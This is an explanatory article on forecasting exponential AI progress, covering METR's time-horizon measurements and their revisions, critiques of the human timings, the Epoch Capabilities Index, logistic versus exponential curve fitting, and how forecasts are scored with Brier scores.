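# Forecasts of exponential AI progress: how far trends carry across fields, and how well past forecasts have done

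## What an exponential forecast claims and how it is scored

Forecasts of exponential AI progress assume that a quantity that has grown by a constant factor per month or per year will keep doing so. Researchers, heads of AI laboratories and professional forecasters have made such forecasts for years, but they drew far more attention in 2026, when AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that in September a model built by OpenAI took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

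Prominent people expect the same of other sciences soon. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in September that AI-powered biology is on an "exponential trend" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*). In October, his co-founder Jack Clark told an audience of economists and bankers to expect significant and rapid change, in a lecture he published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

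### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose someone argues that AI's ability in mathematics has grown exponentially, and that AI will therefore make equally important discoveries in biology by 2028. This argument depends on three claims: that the trend in mathematics is real, that it will continue, and that it also holds in biology. Any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

Researchers check whether the trend is real mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI models. Most of these measurements concern frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at the time of their release. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures or estimates how long people need for each of its tasks, mostly in software and AI research. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate its time horizon,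 which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates used mostly the same models. The growth therefore appears in both versions of the test, but its rate is much less certain.

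More data of the same kind cannot settle whether a trend will continue. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The relevant evidence is about the causes of the trend: how much computing power companies can still add, whether researchers keep finding better methods, and how far AI speeds up AI research. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) treat AI's new mathematical ability as a fact. They say it is unclear how far the trend will go, but they see good reasons to expect more of it.

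To show that the trend holds in another field, a forecaster needs data from that field or, failing that, an argument that the two fields are alike in relevant ways. Mint makes such an argument for theoretical physics, on the grounds that it is closely related to mathematics. The argument is decent for physics but weak for biology, where an answer may take months of laboratory work. Mathematics and coding also have an unusual advantage because many of their tasks are verifiable, meaning that a computer can check the result quickly and automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries tasks and its developers adjust it towards the attempts that scored well. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains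 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

Someone who is 90% sure that a trend is real, 70% sure that it will continue if it is real, and 50% sure that it will carry over to biology if it continues should put the probability of all three at about 32% (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5). Biology may also speed up for other reasons, in which case the forecast would be correct even though the argument for it was wrong.

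### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor per unit of time. If it starts at x₀ and has a doubling time of d, then after a time t it equals x₀ × 2^(t/d). Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the quantity by equal factors. Forecasters like to plot it this way because they can extend the line through past data and read off the date when the quantity is predicted to reach a given level.

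No real process grows like that forever. The usual alternative is the logistic curve, a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. An epidemic is the standard example, because each infection leaves fewer people to infect.

Early on, a logistic curve is very hard to tell apart from an exponential. It runs only 10% below its initial exponential at a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below at half its ceiling. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. That interval includes 640 minutes, twice the estimate, which is as large as the gap between the curves at half the ceiling. One new model therefore cannot show whether progress has begun to fall below the exponential.

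Benchmark scores level off because a score in percent cannot pass 100, and on a chart this looks just like AI slowing down. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023 and that many frontier models have since clustered in the high 80s. The benchmark had reached saturation, the point at which models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

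People have also announced the bend too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects examples, among them United Nations projections that kept expecting falling birth rates to flatten out and yearly forecasts of solar power that kept expecting new installations to level off. The post grants that every exponential ends. Its complaint is against assuming that the end comes just when somebody sits down to analyse it. For a process that nobody understands, it proposes Lindy's law as the default: expect the process to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the present era of AI began in 2019, the median expectation is seven more years, and the post puts the chance of an end within two years at 22%. (The figure follows if the chance of lasting a further t years is 7/(7 + t).)

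This rule is a reasonable default, but its result depends heavily on the start date. METR's data show faster growth since 2024, and if that counts as the most recent change in the trend, the rule gives a median of about two more years. The post itself says an understanding of the process is preferable where one is available, and a partial one is available for some inputs to AI, such as data centres.

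### Why the rate matters so much

People who agree that a curve is exponential can still make very different forecasts if they assume different doubling times. METR originally estimated a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025, which gives about 3.4 doublings over 24 months, or an 11-fold rise. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at tenfold a year. That is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months, which gives 6.7 doublings over 24 months, or a 100-fold rise.

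The table compares these two rates with three that METR fitted to its own data in January 2026. The last column shows how long it would take, at each rate, for a time horizon to grow from five hours to 2,000 hours (roughly a working year).

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months | Time to grow 400-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 5.0 years |
| 196 days (METR, 2019–2025) | 3.6-fold | 13-fold | 4.6 years |
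| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 6.9-fold | 48-fold | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold | 2.6 years |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 17-fold | 300-fold | 2.1 years |

METR describes 196 days as seven months, though it is nearer six and a half, and that rounding alone lowers the two-year forecast from 13-fold growth to 11-fold. Statistical uncertainty affects the forecast much more. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of between 23-fold and 113-fold over two years. The faster rates are also estimated from shorter periods of data.

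Errors in the starting level matter less than errors in the growth rate. If a measurement overstates today's level by a factor of two, the forecast date is off by one doubling time, however far ahead the forecast extends. The effect of an error in the growth rate increases with every month of the forecast.

### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be scored only if it fixes a date, a quantity or event, and a rule for deciding what happened. Forecasters call settling a question by such a rule its resolution. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. It reports a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th percentile of around 40. The forecast was specific enough for its author to see within about a month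 that the median looked too low, because the estimate for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours.

Most public statements are less precise than this. Amodei describes an "exponential trend" in biology but names no quantity that doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in November that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of AI improving AI, will apparently happen in 2027, but he gave no rule for telling whether it has happened. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster with very many deaths, or of the government's overthrow, within six months. Either outcome would be easy to recognize, but one reader will take "reasonable" to mean 5% and another 40%, so he cannot be shown wrong whatever happens. The quotations come from Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly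 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which adds that most people in the AI safety community think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

A forecast that something will happen "soon" can never be proven wrong, but a forecast that it will never happen can be. According to Mint, the mathematician Alain Connes said in 2000 that the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a reward of $1 million each, were "totally inaccessible to computers". A single solved problem was enough to refute him.

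A forecast and its score can both depend on how the resolution rules define the outcome. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues point to the 69-year gap between these similar-sounding outcomes. They also suspect that forecasting platforms give earlier dates because they have to choose criteria narrow enough to check. Measurements can change too. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 with its new task suite, so a question about time horizons needs to specify the suite.

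### The Brier score and calibration

For questions that have resolved, the standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50% on every question always scores 0.25, so anyone with a higher average would have done better to do the same.

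Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. For a forecaster who believes 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, which is 0.21. Stating zero would give 0.30, and stating 50% would give 0.25.

The same scoring works for a forecast of a quantity if it is split into yes-or-no questions. The time-horizon forecast above is equivalent to giving an 80% chance of more than 15 hours, 50% of more than 24 and 20% of more than 40. If the time horizon is above 40 hours at the end of the year, all three answers are yes, and the scores are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, which average 0.31.

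Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. Measuring it takes many resolved questions. Calibration is also only part of skill, since a person who quotes the long-run average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Sarma and colleagues note that the forecasting platform Metaculus has a strong record on its resolved questions, but they warn that skill on short, well-specified questions guarantees little on long and vague ones. They had no resolved forecasts to examine on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

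### One miss, and ten related ones

Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score 0.81 on a tenth of such questions. A miss is still some evidence against a forecaster, and it should count for more when the forecast was very confident. If one forecaster said 10%, a rival said 40%, and the event happened, the odds in the rival's favour rise by a factor of four, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour the rival 80 to 20. If the first forecaster had said 1%, the odds would rise by a factor of forty.

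A run of misses would be stronger evidence, provided the questions are independent. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance, four or more will happen only about 1.3% of the time, so a forecaster who sees four happen has good reason to doubt the method. But questions about AI are seldom independent. Suppose the ten questions ask whether each of ten famous mathematical problems will be solved, and one new model solves most of them. The forecaster has in effect made one wrong forecast, about how strong the model would be. By a standard formula, n questions whose outcomes correlate at r are worth roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. In the time-horizon example, a single measurement settles all three questions, so they hardly count as more than one test.

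Successes need the same discount when they follow from a single idea. If someone predicted in 2025 that AI would solve ten particular open problems by the end of 2026, and all ten were solved, the ten correct answers would reflect one good idea, perhaps a very good one, about how capable the models would become.

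## Measured trends on software tasks

Many recent forecasts of exponential AI progress rely on one chart, METR's plot of AI models' time horizons against their release dates. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, from April 2026, describes researchers and investors poring over it and AI companies trying to outdo each other's scores. METR published the original trend line in March 2025. Twenty months of newer models now allow an out-of-sample test, which compares a forecast with data that did not exist when the forecast was made.

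### How METR builds a time horizon

METR grades tasks by how long they take humans because AI agents often have the skills for each step but fail to string many steps together, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, all of which a computer can score. Of these, 66 are short tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Most of the others come from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. One is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and another is to make a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast (8 hours).

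METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. The testers were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR used more than 800 of their attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timing.

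Next, each AI model attempts each task about eight times, with software that lets it run commands and use tools. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. For each model it then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the model's predicted chance of success, and h and β are the two numbers METR adjusts to fit the curve. For a task of length h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast p falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon for any other probability, h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, that is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

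METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success, but only 27 minutes for 80% success (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). These figures imply a β of about 0.58, and on that curve the model would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 39% of ten-hour tasks.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length may consistently succeed on some tasks of that length and consistently fail on others. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they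 complete.

### The trend and its revisions

METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The line through all the models gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

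Kwa and colleagues also noticed that progress seemed faster from 2024 on. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, and Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in this faster trend because it rested on only seven frontier models.

METR's researchers were more confident in the slope of the long-run trend than in any one model's time horizon. Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, it would overestimate every model's horizon, which would raise the trend line without making it much steeper.

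The January 2026 revision showed that changing the tasks can also change the slope of the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones shortened the doubling time since 2023, and METR thinks the likely reason is that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 considerably. These long tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, but METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

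In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) also reports that passing more easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the estimate would have been 9 hours if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Including many very long tasks would prevent this, but the suite had none over 30 hours.

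The task suite was becoming too easy for the models, and METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in a progress report for February. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, had already criticized the original suite for having only 14 tasks in the range that determined the leading models' scores, so one or two extra successes would significantly lengthen a model's measured time horizon. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train on anyway.

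In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Later models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon.

On 20 November, METR presented a new suite with far longer tasks and some more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is between those METR found in January for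 models since 2023 and for models since 2024.

### Testing the 2025 trend on later models

When METR published its trend, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a horizon of about an hour. Extending the trend from there with a doubling time of either seven or four months gives predictions for later models. The table compares these predictions with METR's estimates, whose 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

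| Model | 7-month trend | 4-month trend | Estimate, original suite | Estimate, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.3 hours | 8.0 hours | none | 12 hours (5–66) |

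All three models are above the seven-month trend, and on the newer suite so are the lower ends of their intervals. Growth continued in the year after the forecast, probably faster than METR's headline rate.

Time horizons have probably grown faster than a seven-month doubling time, but the evidence is not conclusive, for two reasons. First, on the original suite, the seven-month predictions for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are well inside the intervals, and this suite is the fairer test because METR used it for the forecast. Second, the starting point is uncertain. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and doubling every seven months from 106 minutes would give 5.8 hours by February 2026, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. However, METR's estimate would then have to be much too low for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and much too high for Opus 4.6, and its errors tend to go in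 the same direction for all models.

The growth rate is much harder to determine. Growth from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year is a doubling every 3.3 months, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with doubling times from 2.0 to 5.2 months. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

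Most of METR's own checks lower the 12-hour estimate. Excluding publicly available tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the human times also inflate the estimate, because the tasks that look longest are often those whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this gives about 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone, although METR warns against taking these corrected figures too literally. All of these estimates exceed 3.3 hours, but none reaches 8. It is therefore fairly safe to say that progress beat the seven-month trend, but not that it beat the four-month one.

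The new suite extends the comparison with the trends to 21 months. By November 2026, a seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 8 hours, and a four-month doubling time predicts 38 hours. The faster trend closely matches a working week of about 40 hours, but nobody has published an estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new tasks, so the starting point and end point come from different tests.

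People who relied on the long-run trend predicted progress that was too slow. The 24-hour forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* started from the older rate, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Its author then added a few hours in case the recent speed-up was real. The forecast's 80th percentile was a working week.

Some people also expected faster progress than occurred. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2.3 hours. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps.

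METR's forecast of when the horizon will reach one working month, or 167 hours, is still unresolved. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated a central estimate of mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster trend held. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the horizon to 167 hours around the middle of 2027. These extrapolations could be wrong if growth is not exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis, found that four curve shapes fit the existing data equally well.

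### Witkin's critique

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay published by Transformer, Witkin argues that no one can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's benchmark. He objects to both the tasks and the human completion times.

Witkin writes that the tasks are contrived. METR had said much the same about its tasks, which are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in an environment that doesn't change until the model acts. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for such "messiness", and no model they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. It is a good reason to expect lower success in real work than the horizon suggests, but it is weaker evidence about the trend, because success on the messier tasks had improved at a similar rate to success on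 the cleaner ones, with no sign of a plateau.

Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers in training. By his count, around a third of the HCAST tasks that METR used have public solutions, and almost two thirds carry some risk that models have seen the answers. METR's count for the January 2026 suite is lower, at 28 of 157 tasks. When METR dropped all the public tasks, the 50% horizons of most models changed by no more than 10%, some up and some down, which is evidence against the idea that memorised answers produced the trend. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

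His objections to the human completion times are stronger. METR had only about three successful timings per HCAST task, from people it found mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, so working slowly could earn them more, and only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. Most of them were new to the tasks. On short tasks, the testers whom METR watched on video spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

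METR's own paper reports that, on a small set of problems in METR's code, the engineers who maintain that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. AI models did about as well as the testers' times would predict and worse than the engineers' times would predict. If the ratio held for longer tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for an engineer who knows the code. METR now advises readers to think of a new hire or a freelancer when they see a time horizon.

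This matters a lot to a company deciding what to hand over to AI, but it has less effect on the growth rate. If the estimated time a human needs is too long by the same factor for every task, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time doesn't change.

Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. Nobody can do a ten-second task much faster than anybody else, but an expert may finish a ten-hour task in one hour. His argument is sound. If the testers were as fast as experts on the shortest tasks and ten times slower on the longest, with the gap widening steadily in between, METR's tasks would span a range of about 1,000 to 1 when measured by experts' times, instead of about 10,000 to 1. Growth would still be exponential, but all doubling times would be a third longer, so seven months would become 9.3 and 3.6 months would become 4.8.

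METR's paper contains a real case of such a distortion. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, about half of what they found on their own tasks over a similar period. The likely reason is that the human times for SWE-bench were estimates for engineers who already knew the code, and were especially low for the easiest problems. This made the weaker models look worse than they were, and progress look faster.

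Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, listed his own caveats in a January note for METR (2026). He wrote that he had no idea whether the "true" horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Averaging the human times differently would alone raise them by about 25%. But he stood by the slope, because the tasks vary so widely in length that even an error related to length would not change the doubling time much. He also passed on his colleague Tom Cunningham's worry that, because most of the long tasks have no human timings, a consistent error in estimating those times could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

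Finally, Witkin argues that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, which he expects to be enormous. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty. The intervals around the horizons became 14% wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

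The check could not show whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers. If so, METR would have underestimated the length of the long tasks relative to the short ones, and AI would have improved faster than the chart shows. Witkin's suspicion about expertise would instead imply slower improvement than the chart shows. He is right that the horizons are a poor guide to what AI can do in an experienced engineer's job, but the evidence so far does not support his conclusion that we can learn nothing from the trend.

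### A capability index that needs no human times

Another way to measure progress avoids timing people altogether. A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks in a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. (Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers are among the authors.)

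Old benchmarks are saturated and new ones are too hard for old models, so hardly any benchmark covers the whole period. Ho and colleagues assume that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them. If GPT-2 and GPT-4 were both tested on an old benchmark, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a newer one, it can place GPT-2 and GPT-5 on the same scale.

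The authors fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The formula predicts fairly similar scores for them on WinoGrande, 83% and 93%, but scores of 8% and 94% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 5.

Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. To check how well such a trend predicts, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The line came out slightly too low. They had chosen that date as the hardest test of their method because it fell just before OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All the models that later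 set new records on the index were reasoning models. So the forecast held up fairly well through a major change in how models work, though, like METR's seven-month trend, it underestimated progress.

Their data also suggest an earlier speed-up. In the best fit with a single change in slope, growth rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. This result calls for some caution because, on simulated data with no acceleration, their detector gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. METR's data also show faster growth from about the same time, but they cover many of the same models, so the two findings are not fully independent.

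The speed-up may also not extend to all capabilities. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, though the data from before reasoning models were too sparse to rule one out. Companies' models also differ in ways that a single index score doesn't show. Claude models did better than expected from the index on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images.

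The published index uses larger units. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows a somewhat faster rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models in November 2026 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

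Progress is linear on the index but exponential on METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, with each additional unit multiplying the horizon by about 40. Their 0.55 units a year are therefore equivalent to the horizon doubling roughly every four months. Neither scale is the natural one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that no measure of AI has units of constant size like degrees Celsius, and that nobody can therefore say whether AI capability as such is growing exponentially. The time horizon on software tasks is growing exponentially, and a forecaster can extrapolate it without deciding how much better a model with twice the horizon is.

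## Choosing a curve and fitting it to few points

To extrapolate the time horizon, a forecaster first has to decide what kind of curve it follows. An exponential is the simplest choice, but a curve that is about to level off can pass close to the same points, and so can one that grows faster than any exponential.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Suppose the time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every four months. After t months, exponential growth multiplies it by g = 2^(t/4). A logistic curve with the same start, almost the same early growth and a ceiling of K hours gives

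horizon = K × g / (K − 1 + g)

| Months | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.0 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 339 hours | 84 hours |

After a year, the three curves are within 7% of each other, while the error bars on METR's horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The exponential does not reach twice the curve with a 100-hour ceiling until month 27, when that curve is already at half its ceiling. With a 1,000-hour ceiling, this takes 40 months.

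Estimating the ceiling from the data is even harder. A forecaster who knew the exact starting point and early growth rate, and measured 7.5 hours after a year, would calculate a ceiling of 105 hours. A measurement of 7.9 hours would put the ceiling at about 550 hours, and 8 hours or more would imply no ceiling. With real measurement errors, the estimate is mostly noise. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its data. METR also notes that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but in this example none would be visible after a year, even with a ceiling of 100 hours.

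The four curves in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* show how much the choice of curve affects forecasts. On average, the exponential curve reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, and an accelerating (quadratic) curve reaches it in November 2027. This 10-month gap grows to 31 months for a 125-year horizon. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches either horizon.

Thomas Kwa gives a more extreme case in his January note for METR. He sees a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything humans can would have an infinite time horizon. The timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a parameter for how the difficulty of each doubling changes. Depending on its value, the forecast date for the first AI that can automate coding ranges from 2028 to 2050, and Kwa says there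 is little data for choosing the value.

### The Pennsylvania forecast

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau might be near. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR had also fitted a logistic curve in its original paper, and found an inflection point far in the future.

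The disagreement comes partly from how the two groups measured errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in minutes, so the newest models determine almost the whole curve. A 20% miss adds 1 to the total for a model with a 5-minute horizon and about 1,200 for one with a 173-minute horizon, which was METR's estimate for GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

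The curve from Ge and colleagues had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. This improvement is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the data, since METR's interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max alone ran from 81 to 411 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two curves were optimized for different things.

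They also proposed a reason for a slowdown. In their second model, an AI's time horizon is the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is the capability of the base model, R is the contribution of training it to reason, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. B and R each follow a logistic curve over time, and R is zero for models that do not reason. In the best fit, the inflection point of B is in November 2024 and that of R is in June 2026.

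A product of logistic curves, each representing one technology, can look exponential for a long time. Early on, each technology multiplies the horizon by a constant factor per month. When the first levels off, the second is still growing and keeps the product rising. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves first grows exponentially, then slows as one technology after another levels off, and finally stops growing. They acknowledge that the plateau follows from assuming a fixed list of technologies, and leave others to judge whether another breakthrough as big as reasoning is coming. Their projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

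The paper fits only data that were already available, its main model has more parameters than METR's, and its assumption that the two technologies multiply needs much more testing. It calls continued exponential growth plausible and says it aims to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. Yet its abstract also claims that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has an unhedged title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

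### How the next models compared

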